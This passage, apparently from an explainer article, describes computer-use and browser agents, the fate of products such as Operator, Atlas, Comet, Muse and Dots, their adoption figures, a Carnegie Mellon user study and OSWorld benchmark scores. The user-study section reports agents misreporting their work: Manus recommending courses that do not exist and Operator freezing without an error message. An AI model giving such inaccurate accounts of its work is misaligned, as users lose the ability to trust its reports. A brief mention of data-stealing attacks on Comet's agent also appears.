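# Computer-use and browser agents and their slow commercial uptake

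## What are computer-use and browser agents, and what became of the main products?

Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard to complete tasks for a person. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works only inside a web browser. It can be built into the browser, added as an extension or run on a remote machine. These agents use the same kind of AI model as chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, but they fill in forms, press buttons and send messages themselves rather than only returning text for the user to act on.

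Researchers built such systems for years before companies sold them. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, which appeared in March 2026, Sager, Meyer and colleagues reviewed 87 agents and 33 datasets from the literature of 2018 to 2024. They included systems that act on the interface, even by writing a small program that does the clicking, and excluded chatbots that consult outside tools but only give a person instructions to follow. They judged the agents not yet mature enough for everyday use, but most of the products described below are newer than the systems they reviewed.

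The products also test the claim that economic pressure drives agentization, the change from AI that answers or advises to AI that acts on a person's behalf. The argument is that a system that finishes a task is worth more to a buyer than one that explains how to do it, so competing companies will build agents even where a tool that only advises would be safer. If that is right, the change should show in what people buy and keep using.

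### How the action loop works

Suppose a customer of an online bookshop types an instruction to change their delivery address to 14 Mill Lane. The model cannot operate the shop's website by itself, so it relies on a harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory, retries and limits. The harness opens the shop's page in a browser, takes a screenshot of the window and sends it to the model with the instruction.

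The model then works out what the picture shows and which step should come next. The picture has a small person icon in the top right corner, which on most shopping sites leads to the account, so the model returns a short command, in a fixed format, to click at a point 1,180 pixels from the left edge and 64 from the top. The harness performs the click, waits for the page to change and captures a new picture. This one shows an open menu with "Orders", "Addresses" and "Payment", and the model returns a click on "Addresses". This repeated cycle of observing the screen, choosing an action and performing it is called the action loop. Filling in the form takes several more turns: a click in the street field, a command to select the old text, a command to type the new text, the same three steps for the postcode, and a click on "Save". Even a task this small can easily take ten turns or more.

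The model also uses each new picture to check whether its last action worked. If a cookie notice covered the "Save" button and the click did nothing, the model has to see this in the next picture, close the notice and click again. Some errors don't show on the screen. The shop may display "Address saved" even if it stored the new address only for future orders and a parcel already in preparation still carries the old one.

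The user has to step in when a site requires a login. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes how this worked in the product of that name, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The agent worked from screenshots of a virtual browser window, and when it reached a login page, it paused and asked the user to take control of that window. The system captured no screenshots while the user typed a password, and afterwards the agent tried to resume where it had stopped. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, users of ChatGPT's current browser instead enter their username and password in a separate secure form, which passes them straight to the remote browser without showing them to the model. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing.

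The user may also be involved at the end, through a confirmation step, where the agent must stop and get the user's approval before acting. OpenAI designs these steps for actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment, such as a payment or a confirmed booking. Changing an address is a state-changing task, meaning that it alters something outside the conversation, but it does not clearly fit that rule. The customer can quickly change the address back, but a parcel already sent to the wrong house is harder to recover.

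### Pixels, page code and direct interfaces

An agent that works from screenshots can use anything a person can see on a screen, including websites, spreadsheets and old accounting programs that are no longer supported. Google's browser agent, Project Mariner, took frequent screenshots, recognised buttons and text in them, and then clicked or typed. According to Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026), processing a stream of images takes a great deal of computing power and can make an agent slow and prone to selecting the wrong option.

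On web pages, the model can work from text instead of a picture. A page reaches the browser as HTML, code that lists every heading, field and button as text, and a harness can give the model that text. It can also give the model the accessibility tree, a labelled outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. In that outline, the last step of the bookshop task would appear as something like "button: Save address", and the model could pick the button by its label without estimating coordinates.

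But the outline is only as good as the labels that the site's developers wrote. A button with only a picture of a floppy disk may have no label. The raw code of a commercial page runs to thousands of lines, much of it for layout and advertising. Sager and colleagues found that many research agents relied on unrealistically clean HTML, which limited how well they worked on real websites. They therefore recommended combining screenshots with low-level mouse and keyboard control, because visual input varies less between programs. They also found that the field was shifting from text towards images.

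Commercial products have not settled on either approach. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software with little step-by-step direction. *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI's documentation for the agent's browser add-on, lists both page text and screenshots among the material that enters the model's working context. In August 2026 Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic, introduced Kitesurf, a browser for agents that largely ignores the visual side of a page. *297天后回收Atlas，OpenAI产品战略之变*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports a test of Kitesurf on 14 web addresses. For tasks on page code, it used about a seventh of the memory and less than a third of the processor time of Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome. These figures do not show how often an agent finishes its task with Kitesurf.

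Both methods make software use an interface designed for people. An API (application programming interface) lets software send requests directly to a server instead. If the bookshop offered one for changing addresses, the agent would send a single structured request with the customer's number and new address, and the shop's server would confirm the change or report why it had failed. The agent would not have to find an icon or get past a notice, and the reply would be stronger evidence of success than a screenshot. But the shop has to build the API and grant access to it, and most shops have not built one for this purpose.

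OpenAI's help page advises users to choose a connected app over the cloud browser whenever the app supports the task, and ChatGPT may make the same choice on its own. OpenAI added an intermediate option on 31 August 2026, when, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, the browser in ChatGPT's desktop app became able to use tools that websites offer to agents through a standard called WebMCP. The bookshop could publish a "change address" tool on its page, and the agent would call it instead of filling in the form. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* cautions that not every website supports such tools and that ChatGPT may fall back on ordinary browsing where they are unavailable.

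An agent that reads email through an API and books a table through a connected app has acted for its user without operating a screen. The newest agents both use such connections and operate screens, so their popularity is better evidence about agents in general than about computer use.

### The products, from October 2024 to December 2026

| Product | Maker | Launch | Price or access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
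| Computer use | Anthropic | October 2024 | Beta for developers | Followed by a browser extension for subscribers |
| Project Mariner | Google | Prototype in 2024, wider introduction in May 2025 | Top subscription tier, about $250 a month | Closed 4 May 2026; functions moved to the Gemini API and Gemini Agent |
| Operator | OpenAI | January 2025 | Pro plan, then $200 a month | Absorbed by ChatGPT agent in July 2025; website closed |
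| Comet | Perplexity | 9 July 2025 | $200 a month at first, later free | Still in existence in July 2026, with little momentum |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 17 July 2025 | From $20 a month, with a cap on messages | Withdrawn in mid-2026; ChatGPT Work replaced it |
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | 21 October 2025 | Free on macOS; agent mode for paying users | Closed 13 August 2026; agent functions moved to ChatGPT and Codex |
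| Claude in Chrome | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 for all Max subscribers | Max plan, in beta | Later gained controls for organisations |
| ChatGPT Work | OpenAI | 9 July 2026 | Every plan on the desktop; paid plans except Go on web and mobile | Current; control of Chrome tabs since 15 October 2026 |
| Muse | Meta | Autumn 2026 | Open to people in the US and Canada | Current |
| Dots | OpenAI | 29 September 2026 | Pro, from $100 a month; Plus, at $20, since 2 December | Current |

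Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, entered the market in October 2024 with a product for programmers. Customers could use the model's computer-use ability through an API, but had to supply the computer and much of the harness themselves. Sager and colleagues count it among the first commercial prototypes, along with one that Google DeepMind showed the same year. A version for ordinary subscribers took another year to become widely available. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome release notes*, the browser extension opened to all Max plan subscribers on 24 November 2025, after months of testing. The same release let users schedule recurring tasks and approve a whole plan at the start, which the agent then carried out without asking again. This spares users most of the interruptions, but also removes most of their chances to catch an error.

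OpenAI reached consumers sooner with Operator, released in January 2025, which ran a browser on OpenAI's own machines to fill in forms and place orders. In July, OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT agent, which combined the remote browser with deep research, ChatGPT's function for long investigations on the web. Operator had worked only through the browser. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*, the new agent could also draw on accounts such as Gmail and GitHub and call other companies' APIs.

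The price fell steeply at the same time. ChatGPT agent was included in the $20-a-month Plus plan, according to BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High*, though Plus subscribers got 40 messages a month and Pro subscribers 400. Each new task counted towards the cap, but answers to the agent's questions did not. Forty tasks a month is little more than one a day, too few for anyone who wanted to hand over small errands routinely.

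In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a complete browser meant to replace Chrome or Safari, and therefore a larger commitment for users. A sidebar could answer questions about the page on display, and in agent mode ChatGPT operated the page itself. In OpenAI's example, a user planning a dinner party supplies a recipe, and ChatGPT finds a supermarket, fills the basket and orders the delivery. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* offered the browser to free and paying Mac users, limited agent mode to the Plus, Pro and Business plans, and promised Windows and phone versions soon. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI released only the Mac version.

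Perplexity, a start-up known for its AI search engine, had launched a similar browser, Comet, three months earlier. According to Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026), the iPhone version reached third place in Apple's American app store in March 2026. Within days, security researchers published attacks that stole data through the browser's agent, and an American court ordered Perplexity to switch off automated purchases on Amazon. Comet survived, but Clubic reports that its appeal to the general public did not recover.

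Unlike OpenAI and Perplexity, which built consumer products around these agents, Microsoft and Amazon mostly targeted businesses and programmers. In 2025, Microsoft added computer use to Copilot Studio, its kit for building company agents. In March of that year, Amazon released a research preview of Nova Act, a browser agent for developers.

OpenAI's next attempt was an agent for office work. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026 as an agent that can work on a project for hours and deliver finished documents, spreadsheets and slides. Operating a screen is only one of the ways it does this. It has a browser inside the desktop app, another on a remote machine for tasks started on the web or a phone, and a Computer Use function that clicks, types and moves files on the user's own computer. In the desktop app, Work came with every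 plan, including the free one. The lowest price of an OpenAI agent that could operate a browser had therefore fallen from $200 a month to nothing in eighteen months, although each plan still limits how much people can use it.

ChatGPT's Chrome extension can act as either a tool or an agent. On 15 October 2026 OpenAI gave it access to the user's open tabs (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). In Chat mode ChatGPT reads the tabs and answers questions about them. In Work mode it also operates them, so it can send a message or submit a form on a site where the user is already signed in. One of OpenAI's sample instructions tells the agent to complete a registration form and stop before submitting it, so the user includes the confirmation step in the instruction. OpenAI announced the update for all ChatGPT plans, but Rijo found it unclear whether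 that covers control of the tabs or only the extension.

Dots, the most independent of these products, are standing assistants that OpenAI introduced on 29 September 2026, each with its own computer in the cloud. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do alone, and it keeps working between conversations without waiting for an instruction each time. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot detects the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. At launch a personal account needed the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that OpenAI extended dots to Plus on 2 December and that American subscribers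 still approve a dot's purchases, through a payment function called ChatGPT Wallet.

Meta had its own personal agent, Muse, on the market by that autumn. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, treats the cheaper access to Dots as a move in OpenAI's competition with Meta. Forlini describes both Dots and Muse as assistants that complete tasks without waiting for a prompt.

### Which products died, and which functions moved

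Four of the ten products in the table no longer exist under their own names, and in each case the maker said the technology would continue elsewhere. Companies have reasons to present a closure as a merger, so these statements need checking against what users could do before and after the change.

This holds up well for Operator. On the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it announced that the new product included Operator's core functions and that Operator's separate website would close within weeks. The new product also connected to subscribers' apps and cost a tenth as much.

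ChatGPT agent lost about three quarters of its weekly users within months, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*. OpenAI still listed agent mode among ChatGPT's functions on 4 June 2026. After OpenAI launched Work in July, subscribers found the menu entry gone and complained in *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. Some of them had tested Work as a replacement and found that on the web it could open LinkedIn but could not continue once the site asked for a login. OpenAI added signed-in websites to Work's browser on web and mobile on 25 August, nearly seven weeks after the launch. Until then, Plus subscribers who had used the old agent for tasks that required a login had lost that function on those devices.

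More was lost with Atlas than with the other products, and sources disagree about when it closed. OpenAI announced the closure on 9 July 2026 and gave 9 August as "the current targeted date", according to MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. OpenAI repeated that date in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, its guide for users who had to move their data. However, a user told 华尔街见闻 that a late-July notice in the browser set the closure for 6 pm Pacific time on 13 August. The 13 August date is thus a revision of the original target and the better guide to when Atlas stopped. OpenAI's current help page, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, confirms the retirement but does not give a day.

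The ability to operate web pages moved from Atlas into ChatGPT. OpenAI's release notes show that it gained support there for several tabs at once, downloads and logins, and from 31 August an extension for Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi as well as Chrome. The Atlas browser itself disappeared, and bookmarks, open tabs and history did not transfer automatically. Former users told 华尔街见闻 that the browser in the new desktop app felt like a web page stuck into a chat program. One missed the bookmarks and the sidebar, and had also relied on a store of saved instructions that she could run with a click. These people had used Atlas almost daily for nine months, so we can infer little from their regret about the larger number who tried it once or never.

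The closure also does not by itself prove that the public rejected the agent, because OpenAI was cutting back generally in 2026. In March it announced the end of Sora, its video generator, and Fidji Simo, its head of applications, warned staff against distraction by side projects. The browser earned no separate revenue, so it was an obvious candidate for closure whatever its users thought of agent mode.

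Google's Project Mariner ended with less notice. Google moved staff off the team in March 2026 and shut the service down on May 4, according to a notice on its web page that APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026) reproduces. Google directed people with complex tasks to Gemini Agent, part of its Gemini assistant, and gave developers most of Mariner's features through the Gemini API. It had also begun to build agent functions into Chrome, where they need no separate product.

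Clubic concluded that Atlas had failed as a separate browser but that its function had survived. People have to leave the browser they already use to adopt a new one, and Chrome holds about 71 per cent of the world market. OpenAI's later extension doesn't require them to switch, and it works in the windows where they are already signed in to their shopping and email accounts.

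## How many people use them, and why did many stop?

The most detailed figures for ChatGPT agent come from The Information, an American technology news site. It reported in January 2026 that the agent peaked at four million weekly active users among ChatGPT's paying subscribers around its launch in July 2025, and had fewer than one million a few months later. A weekly active user is someone who used the agent at least once that week, by the company's definition of use. Both numbers come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project, so they are weaker evidence than a published count.

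At the agent's peak, 35 million weekly users were paying for ChatGPT and 680 million people used it in total. The agent therefore reached about 11 per cent of paying users and 0.6 per cent of all users. Its later user count equals less than 3 per cent of those paying users, and the share would be lower still if the number of paying users had grown since July.

OpenAI had wanted 10 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent and missed that goal, according to the same site's earlier reporting. If the goal covered all weekly users, it was 68 million people, nearly twice as many as paid for ChatGPT. If it covered only paying users, it was 3.5 million, which the agent passed at its launch peak before losing most of the people who had tried it.

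OpenAI also halved the revenue it expected from selling agents in 2025, to $1.4 billion. That forecast covers agents in general, so we can't tell from it how much of the shortfall came from this one product. A year earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he expected the first agents to join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce.

The fall in weekly users probably overstates how many people gave up an established habit. Many subscribers try a new feature once, at launch, to see what it does. A weekly count also misses occasional users. Someone who uses an agent to book two holidays a year may be a satisfied customer but counts as inactive for the other fifty weeks. Plus subscribers, who were limited to 40 messages a month, could not have used the agent heavily every day.

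Even so, fewer than one million of the 35 million people who paid for ChatGPT used its agent in a given week, which is low for a feature included in the subscription. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that buyers value AI that acts more than AI that advises, at least for the agents of 2025.

### AI browsers against Chrome

To use Atlas or Comet, people had to change browser, and few did. According to *OpenAI用1年时间证明，你并不用为AI换浏览器* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 极客公园, all AI browsers together held less than 1 per cent of the market in the year before Atlas closed. Chrome's share stayed at around two thirds, moving by no more than two percentage points. Clubic puts Chrome's share at 71 per cent. Firms measure browser share differently, but Chrome is far ahead of the AI browsers on either figure.

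User counts for the small browsers are rough. In March 2026 the venture capital firm a16z left AI browsers out of its ranking of the top hundred consumer AI apps because they did not show up in ordinary traffic statistics. One likely reason is that a browser built on Chromium can identify itself to websites as Chrome, so its visits would be counted as Chrome's. 极客公园 puts Comet, the largest of the group, at around ten million monthly users and Atlas lower, but does not explain where the numbers come from. Ten million people would be well under 1 per cent of web users.

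Market share is also a poor measure of agent use. It includes people who used Atlas but never opened agent mode, and it leaves out anyone who ran an agent through a Chrome extension or on a remote machine.

### What people delegated in Comet

Perplexity's records show in much more detail what people use an agent for. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied people who used Comet on a desktop computer from its launch on 9 July 2025 to 22 October. They measured overall patterns across all of these users, who numbered in the millions and made hundreds of millions of queries. They compared occupations in a random sample of 100,000 users, and classified tasks in another sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent. Yang works at Harvard and the five other researchers work at Perplexity, which had a product to promote but also had data that no outsider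 could have collected.

The study counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on another application, such as an email or calendar program, through a direct connection, so ordinary web searches did not count. It also excluded business customers, anyone who had opted out of having their data used for training, and the sample instructions that Comet shows new users.

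Comet's earliest users made the most agentic queries per person, largely because they had access for longer. Subscribers to the $200 plan and selected people from a waiting list got access first. They were 4.3 per cent of users and made 18.9 per cent of agentic queries. People who got access when Comet opened to everyone on 2 October were 67.4 per cent of users and made 32.7 per cent of the queries. The first group made nine times as many queries per person as the last, but had fifteen weeks to make them, while the last had less than three. Per week of access, the first group made less than twice as many queries per person.

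Agent use also varied by country and occupation. Across the hundred countries with the most agent users, the number of users per million people correlated strongly with income per head (0.85 on logarithmic scales) and somewhat less strongly with years of education (0.75). People in digital technology were the largest occupational group, with 28 per cent of agent users and 30 per cent of queries, but they were also 26 per cent of all Comet users, so they were only slightly more likely than average to use the agent. Marketing and sales workers were 7.2 per cent of Comet users but made 10.5 per cent of agentic queries. Use was lower in some jobs where much of the work happens away from a screen. Healthcare workers made a third fewer queries than expected for their numbers, and people in manufacturing and public safety made barely half as many as expected.

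About 55 per cent of the queries were personal, 30 per cent professional and 16 per cent educational. Yang and colleagues sorted the queries into 90 kinds of task, and ten of these account for 55 per cent of all queries. The right-hand column below is a judgement about whether each of the ten is state-changing.

| Task | Share of agentic queries | Does it alter anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with course exercises | 9.4% | Only if the agent enters the answers |
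| Summarise or analyse research information | 6.7% | No |
| Create or edit documents and forms | 6.6% | Yes |
| Search or filter products | 6.4% | No |
| Search or filter research information | 6.0% | No |
| Summarise or analyse product information | 5.2% | No |
| Manage account settings and profiles | 4.3% | Yes |
| Summarise or analyse course materials | 3.7% | No |
| Navigate courses | 3.3% | Rarely |
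| Search or filter social media posts and messages | 3.3% | No |

The list does not include buying, although the companies' demonstrations usually show it. Users often had the agent find and summarize information, which a chatbot also does. The agent could do this on pages that a chatbot may not reach, such as a course site behind a login, which was probably part of its appeal. Google's document tools, email services, LinkedIn, YouTube and Amazon together accounted for 43 per cent of queries.

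These figures support agentization only in a weak sense. Many people let software take over their browser, but much of what they asked for was still advice or information. The small differences between tasks are also weak evidence, because the program that labelled the queries agreed with a reference set of 1,000 on the kind of task 81 per cent of the time. The program that decided whether a request needed browser control was right about nine times out of ten when it switched the agent on, and it missed about one in ten of the requests that needed it.

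The study is less useful on whether people kept using the agent. Use grew throughout the period, and faster after Comet became free, but total use can grow while many existing users leave if enough new ones join. Yang and colleagues report "stickiness", meaning that a person's next query tends to be on the same topic as the last. This tendency was strongest for productivity, learning and career topics and weakest for travel. Travel and media also made up a smaller share of all queries than of people's first queries, while productivity, learning and career made up a larger share. We would expect this if people tried the agent on a holiday search and then found more routine uses for it at work or in a course, but the data don't show how many people never made a second query.

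### Muse and Dots

The numbers for autumn 2026 are far larger. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Veiga dates the launch to August, but *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 8 September. The later date fits better with Zuckerberg's remark that Muse had been out for a month and a half, as reported in an abridged Chinese translation of the call (东方财富网, 2026, *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会*).

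An account shows only that someone finished the setup. Two other sources come closer to measuring use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* draws on Meta's internal data from a few weeks after the launch, and Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026) reports estimates by Sensor Tower, an outside firm that measures app use. Muse's audience in its first weeks ranged from 2.5 million to nearly 11 million people, depending on the measure.

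| What the figure counts | Muse | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads since launch, to about 21 October | 10.9 million, of which 10.2 million in the US | Sensor Tower estimate |
| Accounts set up by 21 October, US and Canada | More than 10 million | Zuckerberg |
| People who used it in some way in a week | More than 4 million | Meta's internal data |
| People who gave it at least one instruction in a week | More than 3 million | Meta's internal data |
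| People who used it on 16 October | 2.5 million | Sensor Tower estimate |

The two weekly figures describe the same product over the same period, and the looser definition of use adds about a million people. Neither figure is wrong, since someone who only reads a message the agent sent between conversations has arguably used it. The Information's report on ChatGPT agent does not include the definition OpenAI applied, so the two products can be compared only roughly. A few weeks after launch, Muse had about as many weekly users across two countries as ChatGPT agent had at its peak, although Muse was free and ChatGPT agent was open only to subscribers.

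None of these measures counts delegated tasks. A daily user may only chat, while someone who opens the app once may leave it watching flight prices for a month. Zuckerberg came closest when he said that more than a quarter of Muse's users did something related to shopping, with an average order of over $200. An order is a state-changing task, so people are trusting Muse with money, which differs from what Yang and colleagues saw in Comet a year earlier. But "related to shopping" can include comparing prices without buying, and the average order size doesn't show how many orders there were.

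The evidence on Muse's retention, the share of new users who come back after a set time, is fairly good so far. Sensor Tower estimates that 30 per cent of American users were still using it after seven days and 23 per cent after fourteen. The averages for rival AI apps, among which Ammon News names ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, were 19 and 16 per cent. Muse had therefore lost more than three quarters of its new users within two weeks, but the average was lower for a group that includes ChatGPT, now one of the most widely used products in the world. Zuckerberg said that about 25 per cent of the people who had set Muse up used it on any given day. With 10 million accounts, that would be 2.5 million daily users, the same as Sensor Tower's estimate for 16 October.

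The bank BNP Paribas gave a less favourable assessment in early October. 卜 reports in *Meta Muse爆红后遇留存瓶颈* that the bank's analyst Nick Jones found people opened Muse less often than Google, ChatGPT, Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook, and concluded that it had not yet become part of their daily routine. This is compatible with Sensor Tower's estimates because Jones compared a month-old app with products whose users have had years to form habits, while Sensor Tower compared only new users.

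The bigger doubt is whether Muse is keeping its users. Its figures cover only six weeks, whereas ChatGPT agent lost its users over several months. Meta also devoted an estimated 39 per cent of its own advertising spending to Muse in October, up from 23 per cent in September. Advertising on that scale can bring in enough new users to keep the daily total rising even if many earlier users have stopped. New users also raise the share of accounts in use on a given day, because people are most active just after they join. A count of how many September users were still giving Muse instructions in December would be better evidence than any of the totals.

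There is no comparable count for Dots. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes the launch as generally well received. Altman had told her that OpenAI began with Pro subscribers because Dots need a lot of computing power and because a limited release would show how people use them. According to Forlini, OpenAI described those subscribers to reporters as power users and eager early adopters, so even good numbers from the first two months would be weak evidence about ordinary customers. Later numbers will also need careful interpretation, because OpenAI has switched Dots on by default for its Enterprise customers, and many people now have access to one without having asked for it.

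### What first-time users ran into

Usage figures show that people stopped using agents, but not what they experienced before stopping. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), Shome, Krishnan and Das of Carnegie Mellon University watched 31 people use an agent for the first time. They had first reviewed how companies advertised 102 products as agents, sorted the advertised uses into operating other software, creating things such as slides, and research or advice, and chosen one task of each kind. Participants planned a three-day holiday with flights and lodging, made slides for a ten-minute talk, or worked out how best to spend $2,000 on their own development.

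The participants, 23 men and 8 women, came from social media and from Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent of this kind. Each completed two 20-minute tasks and an interview during an hour-long video call. They used OpenAI's Operator or Manus, a general-purpose agent that also controls its own computer, and described aloud what they thought was happening.

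Most people completed their tasks with reasonable success, though the researchers had picked tasks they knew the agents could do. Participants also liked the products. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, Operator averaged 88.8 for the holiday task and 69.8 for the slides task, while Manus averaged 78.0 for the holiday and 90.6 for the slides. Each average comes from only 10 to 13 people.

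Shome and colleagues group the problems in how people and agents worked together into five barriers. Many participants did not know what the agent could do or how much to tell it, so they saw the opening instruction as a gamble and felt they had to get it exactly right. When Operator asked them to take over the screen and sign in to Google Slides, some thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves. One complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me".

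Some participants did not trust the agents with their passwords, and one would not give the agent a Google account. Another lost confidence because the agent planned a hotel stay without asking whether the guest wanted one bed or two. People also differed in how closely they wanted to work with the agents, and the agents adjusted poorly. One participant, who knew little about bats, asked for a talk about them and got a series of photographs with hardly any text. Others wanted a pause button, or found it quicker to start again than to have a slide corrected. Manus reported its progress in so much detail that some people could not find the important steps.

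The last barrier was that the agents did not recognise their own failures. Manus recommended courses that did not exist. Operator often got stuck on presentation websites, possibly because those sites block automated visitors, and usually froze without an error message. Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one such error, and several either did not notice it or blamed their own computer's settings.

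Shome and colleagues' one-hour study of 31 people cannot show why three million subscribers stopped using a different, later product. The researchers did not observe how participants used agents outside the study. They also did not compare agents with chatbots, so some of these problems may be equally common in ordinary chat. But the high ratings and frequent problems they found are consistent with a large launch followed by a quick decline in use. The researchers suggest that novelty explains part of the enthusiasm and that the problems would add up with longer use.

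Survey evidence on trust is thinner. In a poll of American adults with the firm Blue Rose Research, Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) found that 58 per cent of recent AI users had used it in the past week to seek information. The question's examples were looking up a fact, replacing Google and getting product recommendations. The next most common uses were writing (32 per cent) and advice (30 per cent). Epoch AI concluded that most consumers treat AI as a search and writing assistant rather than an agent that completes tasks. That is plausible, but none of the reported categories covers buying or booking something, and the poll asked what people had done, not what they would trust an AI to do. People may not hand a purchase to an AI because they distrust it, or because the need has never come up.

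### Which explanations fit the figures

The person who gave The Information its user numbers also said they fell because people did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that uses a browser. The Decoder lists other reasons, including slow and unreliable performance, security worries, and users not knowing the agent existed. It also says the name "ChatGPT agent" did not make clear what was new, since ChatGPT could already browse the web and write code, and OpenAI had already called its deep research function an agent.

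Some of the 31 million paying users who were not among the four million at the peak may not have known about the agent, but that does not explain why three million people who had tried it stopped using it.

The effort of changing browsers explains only part of the low use of these agents. ChatGPT agent ran inside a service its users already had open, and most of them still left. That effort is a good reason for the tiny market share of AI browsers, and 极客公园 points out two more: most browsing happens on phones, which Atlas never reached, and Google had put its Gemini assistant into Chrome before Atlas launched.

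The lack of a clear use is harder to test because it overlaps with almost all the other reasons. Forward Future, an AI newsletter, argues that the value of an agent is the work it saves minus the work of managing it, which means choosing a task, explaining it, connecting accounts, watching the agent and checking the result. For the customer who wants to change a delivery address at the online bookshop, typing the instruction, signing in for the agent and confirming that it saved the right address could easily take longer than making the change by hand. The task would be worth delegating if the agent were faster, or so reliable that nobody needed to check it. So people who say they can't think of a use may mean that they can't think of one given agents' current speed and reliability.

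Shome and colleagues gave their participants tasks, and nearly half still ran into errors, so people's difficulties with agents do not all come from not knowing what to use them for. Comet's users chose their own tasks and found plenty, mostly in documents, courses and research. But they had gone to the trouble of installing a new browser, so they were more likely than most people to have a use in mind.

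After ChatGPT agent's decline, OpenAI turned to narrower agents with an obvious purpose, such as one that researches products for shoppers. According to The Decoder, users understand what such a tool is for, and it works more reliably because its makers have fewer features to fit in. Josh Miller, who runs the company behind the AI browser Dia, similarly told Forward Future that agents would be more popular as finished products that do one thing people want. His example is the morning summary that Dia prepares for its users without mentioning an agent. Miller sells such a product, and Muse's millions of weekly users count against the stronger claim that only narrow agents can become popular, since Muse is as general as ChatGPT agent was.

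Muse differs from the agents of 2025 in too many ways to show that people have now found a use for general agents. It has a newer model, a free basic version and direct connections to email and calendars. It can also draw users from Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, and it has a huge advertising budget. Any of these could explain the difference from 2025. OpenAI's decision to offer Dots to $20 subscribers as well as $100 ones is a better test of price alone, but still not a good one, because OpenAI made other changes on the same day. It redesigned ChatGPT's phone app and let Dots sign in to websites through a password manager, which removed one of the obstacles that had stopped people in the Carnegie Mellon study.

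## How often do they finish the task?

AI companies usually use OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks, to measure how often agents finish what they are asked to do. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released it in April 2024. The tasks use ordinary desktop programs, including Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite, the email program Thunderbird and the image editor GIMP.

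For each task, OSWorld starts a virtual machine, or simulated computer, and opens the files and programs that the task needs. In one task, the agent is given an open slide presentation and the instruction "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." It runs its action loop until it stops or reaches its step limit. A script then checks the state of the machine, in this case the presentation, against the required result. Only the result counts, so the agent can use the menus, a keyboard shortcut or a short program that it writes itself. Each task is scored as a pass or a fail, so an agent that duplicated only one of the two slides would score nothing.

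### From 12 to 85 per cent on short tasks

When OSWorld appeared, people completed 72.36 per cent of its tasks and the best agent completed 12.24 per cent, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Agents clicked in the wrong place, did not know how the programs worked, planned poorly over many steps and had trouble recovering from errors. Claude scored 14.9 per cent in 2024, according to GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026).

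OpenAI's Operator scored 32.6 per cent on OSWorld at its launch in January 2025, according to Steel.dev, a leaderboard site that collects published results. OpenAI was charging $200 a month for an agent that failed about two thirds of the benchmark's tasks. The score is a rough guide to what customers experienced, because OSWorld covers much desktop software and they could use Operator only in a browser. But the high failure rate may be one reason why people who tried the early agents did not come back.

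Early in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human score with 72.5 per cent, and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March, reached 75 per cent, according to the technology site Future Humanism (2026). In June, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4 per cent and Claude Fable 5 at 85.0 per cent. Agents' failure rate had fallen from seven in eight tasks to about one in seven in just over two years.

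The comparison with people is inexact because the human score comes from the original tasks and the 2026 agent scores come from a corrected version. XLANG Lab fixed many of the tasks, and the scripts that check them, in a revision described in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Some of the people who failed in 2024 may have been given a faulty task that has since been fixed. The scores are good evidence that agents now finish most short desktop tasks, but weaker evidence that they finish more of them than a person would.

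### How much an OSWorld score measures

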